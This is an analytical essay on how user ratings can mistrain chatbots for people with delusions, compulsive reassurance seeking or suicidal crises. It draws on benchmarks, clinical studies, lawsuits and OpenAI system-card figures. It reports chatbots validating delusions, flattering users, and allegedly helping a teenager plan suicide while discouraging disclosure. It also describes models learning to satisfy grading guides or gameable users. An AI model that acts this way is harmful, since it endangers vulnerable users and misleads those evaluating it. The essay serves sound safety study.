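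The classifiers that Adler used could help find conversations like Brooks's without diagnosing anyone or determining what caused the delusion, because they assess ChatGPT's messages rather than the user's mental state. They would have shown that ChatGPT was agreeing with almost everything Brooks wrote. A company could then reconsider the ratings from the whole conversation, including its innocent beginning. But constant agreement is harmless when the user is right, so somebody would still have to judge whether the claims were true.

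### How newer models respond

Several of the researchers who studied the transcripts have turned them into a test, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026). A model receives part of a real conversation, usually up to 20 messages, and writes the next reply, which another model checks for 16 behaviors. The test uses 589 conversation histories from 18 people. Its "delusional" category covers endorsing a delusion, claiming sentience, bringing up metaphysical themes, and exaggerating what the chatbot can do.

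| Model | Share of replies with delusional content |
|---|---|
| Original chatbots in the transcripts | 86.2% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56.0% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% |

The original figure is high partly because the team chose passages in which the chatbot had behaved badly. Comparisons among the retested models are fairer, and they show a large improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. But newer and larger models were not always better. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo. Among Anthropic's models, 13.6% of replies from the small Claude Haiku 4.5 expressed a bond with the user or had similar relationship content, compared with 27.0% from the larger Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models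 that the test did not cover.

A model that avoids validating delusions can also fail to give grounding answers. Qwen3.5-9B had one of the lowest rates of delusional content, but it discouraged self-harm or violence only 5.0% of the time when the conversation called for it, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

Every additional 100 messages of conversation history raised GPT-5.4's rate of delusional content by about 4 percentage points, even after the researchers accounted for how often the earlier replies had contained such content. A test that uses 20 messages therefore probably understates the problem for someone like Brooks. Because the conversations are fixed, the test also can't show whether a better reply would have changed what the user wrote next, or how the user would have rated that reply.

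*DelusionEval* tests models through developer interfaces (APIs), and the results can differ from what people see in an app. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared API and app responses for GPT-4o and GPT-5. A language model played a user with conspiratorial, psychotic, manic or pseudoscientific ideas in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Research assistants graded every reply for behaviors such as flattery, reinforcing delusions and pushing back.

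In the ChatGPT app, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behavior as GPT-5, after weighting by severity. GPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back against the user. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the developer interface as in the app, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the app, so developer tests can overstate or understate the harm app users encounter. The exact ratios are uncertain because the users were simulated and the graders agreed only modestly (a correlation of 0.41 across individual behaviors). The ratios may also change over time. When Kirgis and colleagues retested the same developer version two months later, its behavior had completely reversed.

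## Compulsive reassurance seeking, where the rater may disown the wish

Many people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) approve of a reassuring answer while wishing they could stop asking for it, unlike a man who is certain that his flat is bugged and stands by his approval of an answer that agrees with him. People with OCD have unwanted, distressing thoughts (obsessions) and do things to relieve the distress (compulsions). Washing and checking are the best-known compulsions, but asking for reassurance is another, and a chatbot can give reassurance at any hour. People with health anxiety, a persistent fear of being seriously ill, seek reassurance in much the same way.

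### Doubt, question, relief

Suppose a woman feels a bump while driving to work and wonders whether she has hit a cyclist. She asks her husband, who says she would have noticed. She feels better at once, but soon she worries that she described the bump badly, and she asks again.

The relief strengthens the habit because people tend to repeat whatever has just ended an unpleasant feeling. It also keeps her from finding out what would have happened if she had not asked. The doubt might have faded by itself, but she credits her husband's answer. Asking can also shift responsibility. One patient would pretend something was wrong with a bathroom tap so that somebody else would be the last person to look at it.

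Halldorsson and Salkovskis (2017) interviewed that patient and 19 others for *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?* All ten interviewees with OCD said that reassurance usually made them feel better, compared with half of the ten with health anxiety. Both groups said the relief was short-lived.

Kobori and Salkovskis introduced a questionnaire with a larger sample in *Patterns of reassurance seeking and reassurance-related behaviours in OCD and anxiety disorders* (2013). The 153 people with OCD and 50 with panic disorder reported that they felt relief after reassurance, but then the discomfort and the urge to ask again returned. A comparison group of 52 healthy people reported no significant return. Because the answers rely on memory, they support this cycle but don't prove that reassurance brings the doubt back.

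### Leaving the question unanswered

Exposure and response prevention (ERP) treats OCD by removing the relief that follows a compulsion. The patient deliberately does something that provokes the doubt, then refrains from the compulsion. The driver might predict that the police will call or that she will be unable to work, then take the same road, feel a bump, and not turn back or ask anyone about it. If neither prediction comes true, she has learned that she can leave the doubt unanswered without the result she feared, which her husband's answers could not teach her.

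*The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) describes the current theory of why this works. The old fear remains, but a new memory of safety competes with it. Reassurance can interfere by ending the uncertainty before the patient has tested her prediction. Therapists therefore often ask relatives to stop giving it.

Trials support ERP, though the size of the benefit depends on the comparison. Laws, Pellegrini and colleagues (2022), in *The Inflating Impact of Waiting-List Controls on Effect Size Estimates*, cite a meta-analysis of 24 studies that found a benefit of 0.75 standard deviations for ERP. They argue that waiting-list comparisons inflate such figures. In *Randomized trial of the efficacy of trial-based cognitive therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder*, the scores of patients who received ERP fell from 26.8 to 15.2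 on a 40-point severity scale and were at 16.1 a year later. Patients who received a different talking therapy did at least as well, with scores falling from 24.9 to 13.2 and then to 12.0.

The timing of improvement also suggests that exposure helps. *Mechanisms of exposure and response prevention in obsessive-compulsive disorder* followed 110 adults through therapy and found that average severity hardly changed until just before the first exposure exercise, then fell. None of these results isolates the effect of withholding reassurance, which is only one part of the therapy, and all of them concern OCD rather than health anxiety.

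Patients agree to ERP and work through it in steps, so a chatbot that simply refused to answer would not be providing it. Halldorsson and Salkovskis compare withholding reassurance to turning off the water for someone who washes compulsively. Their interviewees with OCD felt angry or abandoned when people refused, and most interviewees kept asking or found someone else to ask. The researchers suggest offering support instead, by helping the person cope with the distress without judging whether the danger is real. For the driver, a grounding answer might be "The doubt is back, and it's horrible. What would help you get through the next half hour without checking?" Interviewees with OCD who had sought support found it helpful, so they might rate such an answer well. Seven of the ten interviewees with health anxiety could not recall ever seeking support.

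### Twelve questions in a day

Suppose the driver asks a chatbot instead of her husband. She first asks at 8:00, and the chatbot replies that she would almost certainly have noticed hitting someone. That keeps the doubt away for two hours. Each later answer works for ten minutes less than the one before, but she gives every one a thumbs-up because it brings relief.

| Question | Time | How long the relief lasts | Thumbs-ups so far |
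|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 8:00 | 120 minutes | 1 |
| 4th | 13:30 | 90 minutes | 4 |
| 8th | 18:30 | 50 minutes | 8 |
| 12th | 20:50 | 10 minutes | 12 |

By evening she has given all twelve of the chatbot's answers a thumbs-up, and her doubt is returning within minutes. The chatbot received that many because its reassurance kept failing and she kept asking. If the first answer had settled the matter, it would have received only one. An assistant that answered once and then offered support might have ended the day with one thumbs-up and two thumbs-downs.

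A user who seeks reassurance twelve times on a bad day and approves each reply adds twelve approved examples of reassurance to the training data, while a user whose worry went away adds one. This imbalance exists even though training on individual ratings doesn't reward a model for a user's daily total.

A reviewer who checked any one of the twelve answers would find it kind, brief and probably true. If the driver opened a new chat each time, a veto model like the one Williams and colleagues used to score harm from 1 to 5 would presumably give every chat a 1, so the average would also be 1. Comparing two possible answers to the seventh question wouldn't expose the problem either, since changing one answer would hardly alter her day. To see the problem, the reviewer would have to read all the chats together and notice when each one took place.

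Her ratings could also make the reassurance more confident than the facts allow. Halldorsson and Salkovskis found that people wanted whoever reassured them to seem certain, and those with OCD listened for signs of hesitation. Zaboski and colleagues point out that a chatbot user can rephrase a question or regenerate an answer until it satisfies the doubt. If she rejects "very unlikely" and approves "definitely not", the preference model learns that people like her prefer certainty.

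### Wanting to stop asking

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described this kind of inner conflict in a 1971 essay, "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". He distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do something, such as take a drug, from second-order desires, which are about one's own desires, such as the wish to be free of a craving. Frankfurt imagined an unwilling addict who craves a drug but also wants to abstain, and who wants to act on the desire to abstain. If he takes the drug anyway, he is acting against his own will in an important sense. A willing addict has the same craving but is glad of it.

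The driver at 8:50 p.m. may be like the unwilling addict. One interviewee with OCD said she needed to ask her question "even though sometimes I think I know this is OCD". A thumbs-up would show that the answer satisfied her desire to ask, but not whether she wishes she didn't have that desire.

This sets her apart from the man who believes his flat is bugged. To conclude that his ratings are misleading, a company must rely on someone else's judgment about the microphones. The driver could judge her own ratings misleading if someone asked her at a calm moment whether she wanted twelve answers a day.

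Not everyone who seeks reassurance would disown the wish for it. Halldorsson and Salkovskis note that people with health anxiety tend to consider their fears reasonable, so they may also see nothing wrong with asking about them. Many people with OCD don't know they have it. In *Reassurance Robots*, Barkhuff (2026) cites a report that up to 75% of cases in the United States are undetected or undiagnosed. Someone who has never heard of compulsive reassurance seeking may feel worn out by the questions without wanting to stop asking them.

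Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is still only a desire, and asked why it should outrank the others. The driver may want to stop asking only because she is embarrassed. A better reason to trust her wish is that she forms it knowing that the relief never lasts, whereas she rates each answer when the relief is strongest. Even so, wanting to stop asking doesn't mean she wants a chatbot to refuse, unless she has told it to in advance.

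### Evidence from real and simulated users

Barkhuff read 100 posts about AI on a Reddit forum for people with OCD, and 31 of them described compulsions that involved AI. Many of these posters recognized that they were seeking reassurance and asked the forum how to stop. One suspected that friends saw an improvement because the poster now asked ChatGPT the questions instead of them. Others disagreed that the habit was harmful, and one said that AI reassurance always ended the spiral. The sample wasn't random, and people who post on such a forum are more likely than most to recognize a compulsion.

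A writer with OCD gives a similar account in the British magazine Prospect. The writer knew that seeking reassurance online was a destructive compulsion, but kept turning to ChatGPT because it felt good to have help on hand.

*Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) describes "Hailey", a woman in her twenties with generalized anxiety disorder and depression, but not OCD. She asked ChatGPT whether her emails sounded aggressive, whether a new partner was losing interest and whether graduate schools would accept her. The admissions predictions made her more distressed, but she found it hard to stop asking for them. She raised the problem herself in therapy, saying she worried about becoming dependent.

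Hailey also knew that chatbots flatter people, so she told ChatGPT not to sugarcoat its answers. When it warned her that an answer would be hard to read, she found the answer more credible, but then asked whether ChatGPT was just saying that. Blunter answers did not end the cycle, because she could doubt them too. A single case can't show that ChatGPT made her anxiety worse.

The largest test used only simulated users. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) looked for "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loops", in which replies that seem supportive individually reinforce the process that keeps a person unwell. A language model played users with five kinds of vulnerability, including OCD, and six aims, including reassurance. It held 810 conversations of up to ten turns with nine chatbots, and other models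 scored the replies from 1 to 10 for concerning behavior.

OCD had the lowest average score of the five vulnerabilities, and reassurance had the lowest of the six aims. Scores rose gradually in the OCD conversations and steeply in those about psychosis and mania. The chatbot gave simulated users with OCD more worrying replies when they relied on it emotionally or asked for help making their rituals more efficient.

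The low scores may mean that chatbots handle OCD fairly well, or that the harm is too spread out for the test to detect. The model that scored whole conversations had instructions to look for reassurance loops, so it could have noticed repetition within a chat. But ten turns in one sitting cannot reproduce a doubt that returns over a day or a month, and a simulated user feels no relief. The 27 doctors who helped validate the scores saw only one message and one reply at a time, and each of the driver's twelve answers would look harmless when read that way. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that filters that check single responses largely miss this kind of harm.

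None of these studies recorded how people with OCD rate chatbots' answers, so the driver's twelve thumbs-ups are a guess based on the relief patients describe. Zaboski and colleagues add that no study has yet tested whether reassurance from AI weakens what patients learn from exposure.

### When reassurance is the right answer

Most people who ask whether a mole looks normal or whether they offended a colleague want an answer, and a good one settles their worry. An assistant that treated every worried question as a symptom would be useless and insulting to them. It would also fail people with OCD, who have ordinary questions too.

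It is hard to tell from the first question of the day whether someone is asking compulsively, but repetition makes it clearer. Suppose that 2 of every 100 people with a worry ask about it twelve times and the other 98 ask once. Those two send 24 of the 122 questions, about 20%, and only they ask a third time. An assistant could answer fully the first two times someone asks and switch to support at the third without turning away any of the 98.

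Discounting the two people's ratings would do much less. The other 98 also rightly give reassurance a thumbs-up, so a model trained only on their ratings would still reassure the driver. If it treated each chat as new, it would reassure her all twelve times. To learn when to stop, it would need to see her earlier questions and be trained with some measure of how her day or week had gone.

Real users would be harder to sort, because people also ask again when the first answer was vague or they have forgotten it. Zaboski and colleagues suggest looking at what makes a person stop. Someone using a chatbot for a task stops when the task is finished, while someone seeking reassurance stops when the answer feels right. Sometimes the facts have changed, and a person asking for the third time about chest pain that has just got worse needs a new answer, even if they have health anxiety.

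## Suicidal crises, where the rating comes from a passing state

The driver who asks twelve times about the cyclist might take back her thumbs-ups on a calmer day. For someone in a suicidal crisis, a calmer state may be only an hour or two away. Intent to die often rises and falls quickly, and most people who feel it also want to live. If someone at the worst point gives a thumbs-up to an answer that helps with a suicide plan, the rating is poor evidence of what they want over time. But the same person may be right to give a thumbs-down to an automatic hotline message that addressed nothing they had written.

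Anyone having thoughts of suicide can call or text 988 in the United States, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland. Elsewhere, local emergency services can help.

### How long intent lasts

In *Mapping the Timescale of Suicidal Thinking* (2023), Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues followed 105 adults who had had suicidal thoughts in the previous week. For 42 days, participants used a phone app to rate their desire and their intent to kill themselves, each from 0 to 10. Some surveys came hours apart and others every ten minutes for an hour. Across 20,255 responses, periods of elevated suicidal thinking lasted one to three hours on average. Intent passed faster than desire. A person's current intent helped predict their later intent for only two to three hours, while current desire helped predict later desire for about 20 hours.

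Using only the widely spaced surveys, the team estimated that severe desire lasted 9.5 hours. With the ten-minute surveys, the estimate fell to 1.4 hours. Someone who reports an 8 at noon and another 8 at nine in the evening may have spent most of the afternoon at 2, but without a survey in between, the two short peaks look like one long one.

The peaks can also recur. The median participant had experienced suicidal thoughts on 1,825 days of their life, the equivalent of five years, and people differed greatly in how often their intent rose and for how long.

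Not every suicide is sudden. *Eight 'truths' about suicide* describes people who prepared for their deaths over long periods without those closest to them noticing. According to *Etiopathogenesis of Suicide*, people who die by suicide have often planned for weeks, months or years, and impulsive attempts tend to be less lethal. Research on the hours before an attempt relies on survivors, so it may exaggerate how quickly people who die by suicide decide to do so.

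### Wanting to live at the same time

A person can want both to die and to live within the same hour. *Ambivalence model of suicidality [ABS-model]* (Teismann, Britton and Forkmann, 2024) cites a survey in which 94% of suicidal people had at some point debated whether to live. In another study, half of those who had attempted suicide said they were still ambivalent during the attempt. In such studies, up to 48% of people said they acted less than ten minutes after deciding to. Teismann and his co-authors caution that there is little high-quality research on this ambivalence.

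Interviews with people who had recently attempted suicide give some idea of what happens to the wish to live when someone decides to act. In *Exploring the ambivalence model of suicidality among Iranian patients* (Qaderi-Bagajan, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), 13 of the 15 people interviewed described an inner conflict beforehand, and 12 described a sudden decision. One said her doubts had gone quiet without being resolved.

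Young people who texted a helpline often wrote that they wanted to end their pain or problems more than their lives. One of them, quoted in *An Analysis of Young Clients' Communications About Their Suicidality*, wrote, "I want to leave this world. But I don't want to die." If someone like this gave a thumbs-up to help with a suicide plan, the rating would reflect the wish for relief but not the wish to live. An answer that offered some relief without the plan might have satisfied both wishes.

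### What happens afterwards

Most people who survive a crisis do not go on to die by suicide. In a 1978 follow-up study, Richard Seiden traced 515 people who had been stopped from attempting suicide at the Golden Gate Bridge between 1937 and 1971. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. The people who were stopped may have been more hesitant than those who were not, so the figure may not apply to everyone in a crisis.

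Studies of hospital patients have found similar results. Carroll, Metcalfe and Gunnell (2014) drew on 177 papers in *Hospital Presenting Self-Harm and Risk of Fatal and Non-Fatal Repetition* and estimated that 1.6% of patients died by suicide within a year of harming themselves. A 2002 review of 90 studies estimated that about 1 in 15 had died by suicide after nine years or more, though much of the follow-up data was poor. *Risk of subsequent self-harm, suicide attempts and suicide* (2026) followed young people after their first hospital treatment for self-harm and found that 0.26% died by suicide within a year and about 17% harmed themselves again. The risk of both was highest in the first month. Some patients in these studies had not intended to die, which limits the comparison with suicidal crises.

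Survival also doesn't show that a person is glad to be alive. In the studies Teismann and his co-authors cite, 35% of people who had attempted suicide were glad to have survived, 36 to 43% felt ambivalent, and 14 to 22% regretted surviving. A company therefore cannot justify setting aside a suicidal user's rating by assuming the user will be grateful later.

A better reason is that almost all ratings of help with a suicide plan presumably come from periods of high suicidal intent, which can be a small part of a person's life. Among the adults Coppersmith and colleagues followed, only 6% of responses showed high intent, and those came from 31 people. Someone who died after giving such a rating could not withdraw it.

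Suicidal people can still be good judges of their own minds. In *Do people know how suicidal they will be?* (Coppersmith, Jaroszewski and colleagues, 2024), 94 adults predicted each night how suicidal they would feel the next day. They predicted their level of intent exactly on 57% of days, overestimated it on 28% and underestimated it on 15%. Many of the correct predictions may have been easy, because intent was usually low. Participants also made their predictions at bedtime, so the study doesn't show whether someone whose suicidal intent is at its peak can see that it will pass. Still, people who know their own patterns this well could tell a company, at a calmer time, how they would want an assistant to answer them in a crisis.

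### The Adam Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on August 26. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) makes seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn users, and wrongful death. The central allegation is that ChatGPT "validated, encouraged and assisted" Raine in planning his death, according to *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from the Tech Justice Law Project, one of the organizations representing the family. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the family also alleges OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology in conversations about self-harm.

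On the day the family sued, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that its priority was to make sure ChatGPT "doesn't make a hard moment worse." It acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations and listed some it hoped to improve. In its answer to the court that November, the company denied responsibility for Raine's death, arguing that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

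In January 2026, a judge joined the Raine case with 12 others, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). Whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible was still an open question when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* on December 1, 2026.

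No public evidence shows that Raine rated any of ChatGPT's answers, or that a rating from him trained a model. The case is still relevant to how a company should judge answers in a crisis. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis hotline to Raine but also discouraged him from telling his family about his intentions. A safety test that checked only for a hotline number would have passed some of his conversations with ChatGPT.

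### When a thumbs-down is right

A crisis number can save a life, but a message that contains little else can fail the person who receives it, and a thumbs-down from someone it fails would be accurate. They may have already called the line, be in a room where someone would overhear, or live in a country where the number doesn't work. Or they may have spent half an hour describing a divorce before the assistant dropped the subject and pasted in three lines of standard text.

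In their clinical advice, Teismann and his colleagues recommend talking to a person in immediate danger with understanding and respect, and only then gently raising the reasons they may have to live. They also cite a Samaritans campaign based on the idea that a few words from a stranger can interrupt a crisis. A scripted message only directs the person to such a conversation, and if it reads as a dismissal, they may not seek one.

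There is little direct evidence of how suicidal people experience chatbots' crisis messages. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab that helped compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o, praised GPT-5 for giving advice that fitted a person's symptoms instead of a generic suggestion to call a hotline, but this is an expert's opinion of test conversations. Brandon Estrella, a user, believes GPT-4o talked him out of a suicide attempt, but his is a single account, and other people blame the same model for deaths.

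With so little evidence, complaints from suicidal users are valuable. If a company discarded all their ratings, it would have to judge its crisis messages by the reactions of people who had never needed one. A reviewer may find a message clear and responsible without noticing how it reads to someone who has just admitted, for the first time, that they want to die. If a safety reward gives the maximum score to any answer containing a hotline number, it does nothing to encourage improvement in the rest of the message.

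A thumbs-down may also mean "you wouldn't help me do it," and the two complaints look identical in the data. A company can go wrong by taking all such signals at face value, as Meta did with Love reactions. Its reward model came to score some appropriate refusals too low.

A company can separate complaints about the refusal from complaints about its wording by comparing only answers that decline to help with a suicide plan. If one wording gets far more thumbs-downs than another, the refusal cannot explain the difference, because both answers refused. Even a rating given at the peak of a crisis can be informative here, because the person is well placed to say which message felt colder.

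Users in a suicidal crisis may not know which of two answers would help them more. A soothing answer could get better ratings even if a blunter one persuaded more people to phone someone. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings don't measure how many people a message led to get help, and a company would want to know that before replacing a message users dislike.

### One thumbs-up, taken apart

Suppose a man writes late at night that he can't face another week and asks for help with a plan to end his life. The assistant replies warmly, acknowledges what he said about his week, and helps with the plan. He gives the answer a thumbs-up. He may have liked the tone, feeling heard, or the help. If the company trains on the rating as it stands, all three become more likely.

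For a similar problem, *Finding Effective and Efficient Ways to Integrate Research Advances* recommends that clinicians ask patients to rate their wish to die and their wish to live separately, each from 1 to 10, and track both over time. A single combined score could hide a change in either.

With an assistant's answers, the company can vary one part at a time. Two tones, two levels of attention to what the man wrote, and help or no help with the plan make eight possible answers. Four of them contain the help, and a company should never show those to a suicidal person to see how they rate. The other four are enough to learn about tone and attention. In this invented example, each declines to help with the plan and gives a crisis number:

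| Tone | Responds to what he wrote | Thumbs-up rate | Odds of a thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | No | 20% | 0.25 |
| Warm | No | 33% | 0.5 |
| Flat | Yes | 43% | 0.75 |
| Warm | Yes | 60% | 1.5 |

A warm tone doubles the odds of a thumbs-up, and responding to what he wrote triples them. Training could keep both lessons. The company would also learn from them that the flat, scripted message in the first row fails more because it ignores the person than because it sounds cold.

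Help with the plan needs different treatment. Suppose that in old conversations, warm, attentive answers that also helped with the plan received a thumbs-up 90% of the time. Those are odds of 9, six times the odds for the same answers without the help. A preference model trained on the whole rating would therefore add ln 6, or 1.79, to the reward for helping. Giving that part of the rating zero weight removes the 1.79, but the ratings then favor neither answer, so the company has to override them to train the assistant not to help.

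The parts are also harder to separate than they look in the table. Someone who gets what he asked for may think better of everything else in the answer, including its tone, so the company should learn about tone only from answers that withheld the help. Feeling heard is even harder to separate, because a man who says that nobody would miss him may feel better understood by an answer that agrees than by one that says how lonely that sounds. Both answers respond to what he wrote, but only the second is grounding, and a reviewer would have to mark the difference before the ratings entered the training data. Otherwise the model could learn to agree with his despair, much as the simulated therapist in the experiment by Williams and colleagues went beyond the mildly encouraging answers that had passed review.

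The company could also ask the man the next day whether the answer had helped. His suicidal intent would probably have fallen by then, so he could judge it in a different state of mind. But users who had died could not reply, and some still in crisis would not, so the results would make the assistant look safer than it was.

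## Putting clinicians' judgment in place of users' ratings

A company that can't rely on the ratings users give during a crisis can ask clinicians which answer was better. OpenAI did this in 2025 with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners, and reported large improvements, though the size of the improvements depends on who graded the answers. Clinicians can't read the conversations of hundreds of millions of people, so software has to pick out the conversations that need their judgment, and most of the people it picks out may be mentally well.

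### What the clinicians did

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the work behind that October's update to ChatGPT. OpenAI drew clinicians from a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practiced in 60 countries. They wrote ideal answers to mental health prompts, rated the safety of different models' answers, analyzed answers in more detail and advised on policy. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad answers in sensitive conversations, had outside experts review them, and used them to teach the model and measure its progress.

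Training a model toward a clinician's ideal answer can override users' ratings. OpenAI did not explain how it combined the clinicians' work with users' ratings, or whether it stopped counting thumbs-ups from conversations with users in crisis or holding delusions.

Adding the clinicians' ratings to everyone else's with equal weight would probably not have been enough. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which comes to about 560,000 people, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. If 1% of them rated one answer each, they would produce 5,600 ratings a week, while the clinicians' comparison of models covered only about 1,800 answers. If users in an episode prefer the grounding answer 10% of the time, as in the earlier example, and clinicians prefer it 85% of the time, clinicians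 would have to supply more than 53% of the ratings in these conversations before the reward favored grounding. A company would have to give each clinician's judgment much more weight than a user's, or leave the users' ratings out.

### Different graders, different baselines

OpenAI reported results from clinicians, from automated graders and from live traffic:

| | Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
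|---|---|---|---|
| Users with possible signs in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Clinicians' grades: fall in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Automated grades: share of acceptable answers, August GPT-5 to October GPT-5 | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |
| Live traffic: estimated fall in unacceptable answers since August | 65% | 65% | About 80% |

The 0.15% figure for suicide covers users whose conversations contain explicit indicators of potential planning or intent. The clinicians and the automated graders both assessed deliberately difficult conversations, so the failure rates they found are weak evidence about ordinary use.

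The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, but the other two rows compare it with the August version of GPT-5. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* had already reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer non-ideal answers than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. If the clinicians' 39% reduction measured the same thing, the October update improved on the August version by at most 19%. Yet unacceptable answers fell by 65% in live traffic and by 89% in the automated test, from 73% of answers to 8%.

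Differences between the conversations tested could explain much of this discrepancy. It could also arise because OpenAI used the same guides to train the model and to score it. A model can learn to satisfy a guide without improving as much in the judgment of a psychiatrist who reads the whole answer. The clinicians' grades are therefore the most informative of the three measures, though OpenAI published only the percentage by which undesired answers fell. For example, if GPT-4o had given undesired answers in half of the test conversations about psychosis and mania, the new model would still have done so in about 30%.

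### From clinicians to simulated users

OpenAI now tests for these problems before releasing a model and publishes the results in a system card, the safety document that accompanies the release. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the automated graders in these tests are language models, like those that vetoed conversations in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.

In November 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant, a more conversational model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that it did slightly worse than the October model on the difficult conversations about mental health and emotional reliance, but better than the August model. In live A/B tests it seemed slightly better on mental health and worse on emotional reliance, but OpenAI had low statistical confidence in both results.

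Such tests are imprecise because the events are rare. Among a million users, about 700 would show signs of psychosis or mania in a week. If 5% of them received a bad answer, that would be 35 people, but the count could vary by chance from about 23 to 47.

Before releasing GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI introduced tests in which a simulated user responds to whatever the model writes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives the share of the assistant's messages that complied with policy:

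| Model | Self-harm | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 84.2% | 81.8% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 97.6% | 100% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 92.4% | 100% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 91.3% | 99.9% | 96.3% |

The mental health test may already be too easy, since a score of 100% leaves no room for improvement. The self-harm score fell over two releases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the reasoning model GPT-5.5 also scored lower for self-harm than its predecessor, 93.7% compared with 97.7%. OpenAI considered GPT-5.5 Instant largely comparable to GPT-5.3 Instant and saw no increase in undesirable responses in live tests.

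The percentages are per message, so they can make long conversations look safer than they are. If 91.3% of messages complied and violations occurred independently, about 60% of ten-message conversations would contain at least one violation. Violations probably cluster in particular conversations, which would lower that figure. The simulated users were also designed to be difficult.

OpenAI reports no clinicians' grades in the mental health sections of either GPT-5.5 card. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the tests measure only whether the model violated OpenAI's policy, when he cares most about whether the response helped or harmed the user. He has a point, because checking whether an answer follows a policy does not test whether the policy helps people, even when clinicians helped to write it.

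OpenAI has continued to report progress. Its new voice model, GPT-Live-1, scored 0.84 on synthetic prompts about mental health, compared with 0.57 for the older voice mode. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on every safety evaluation. But OpenAI warns that scores generally can't be compared with those from earlier cards because policies, graders and data have changed, so nobody can follow one measure from October 2025 to the present.

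### Why most flags would be wrong

Before a company can apply clinical judgment to a rating or a conversation, it has to find the right ones. Suppose it runs a detector on a million users, of whom 700 show signs of psychosis or mania. The detector catches 95% of those 700 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

| | Shows signs | Shows no signs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 665 | 9,993 | 10,658 |
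| Not flagged | 35 | 989,307 | 989,342 |
| Total | 700 | 999,300 | 1,000,000 |

Only 665 of the 10,658 flags, about 6%, are right. The detector wrongly flags 1 in 100 people without signs, but those people outnumber people with signs by more than 1,400 to 1. To make half the flags right while still catching 95% of real cases, the company would have to cut the rate of wrong flags to about 1 in 1,500.

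OpenAI compares this problem to screening for a rare disease and accepts some false alarms in order to find a useful share of unsafe conversations. It did not publish its detectors' error rates. Those rates also affect the prevalence estimates, because the detector in this example flags 1.07% of users, 15 times the true rate.

The company could run a second, equally accurate detector on the flagged users. If the two detectors made independent mistakes, 632 correct flags and 100 wrong ones would remain, so 86% would be correct. But their mistakes would probably overlap. For example, both could easily flag a novelist drafting a chapter in the voice of a paranoid narrator.

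### Dropping a rating or changing an answer

If the company drops the ratings of everyone the detector flagged, it loses ratings from about 1% of its users, and nobody sees a different answer that day. The loss hardly matters for recipes or cover letters. It matters more for conversations about frightening beliefs, where novelists, worried relatives and people with real stalkers may supply many of the useful ratings.

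Suppose again that users in an episode prefer the grounding answer 10% of the time and other users prefer it 70% of the time. If each flagged person rated one pair of answers, 66% of their ratings would favor grounding, for a reward gap of 0.67. By dropping these ratings, the company would discard a signal that correctly favored grounding. But if people in an episode rated 20 times as often as the others, they would supply 57% of the flagged ratings. Only 36% of the flagged ratings would then favor grounding, and the gap would be −0.59, so dropping them would help.

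The calculation assumes that the preference model can't separate the two groups any better than the detector can. If it could, it might learn a separate, harmful preference from the 665 people's ratings, as happened with the gameable users in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, even if the 665 rated no more often than anyone else.

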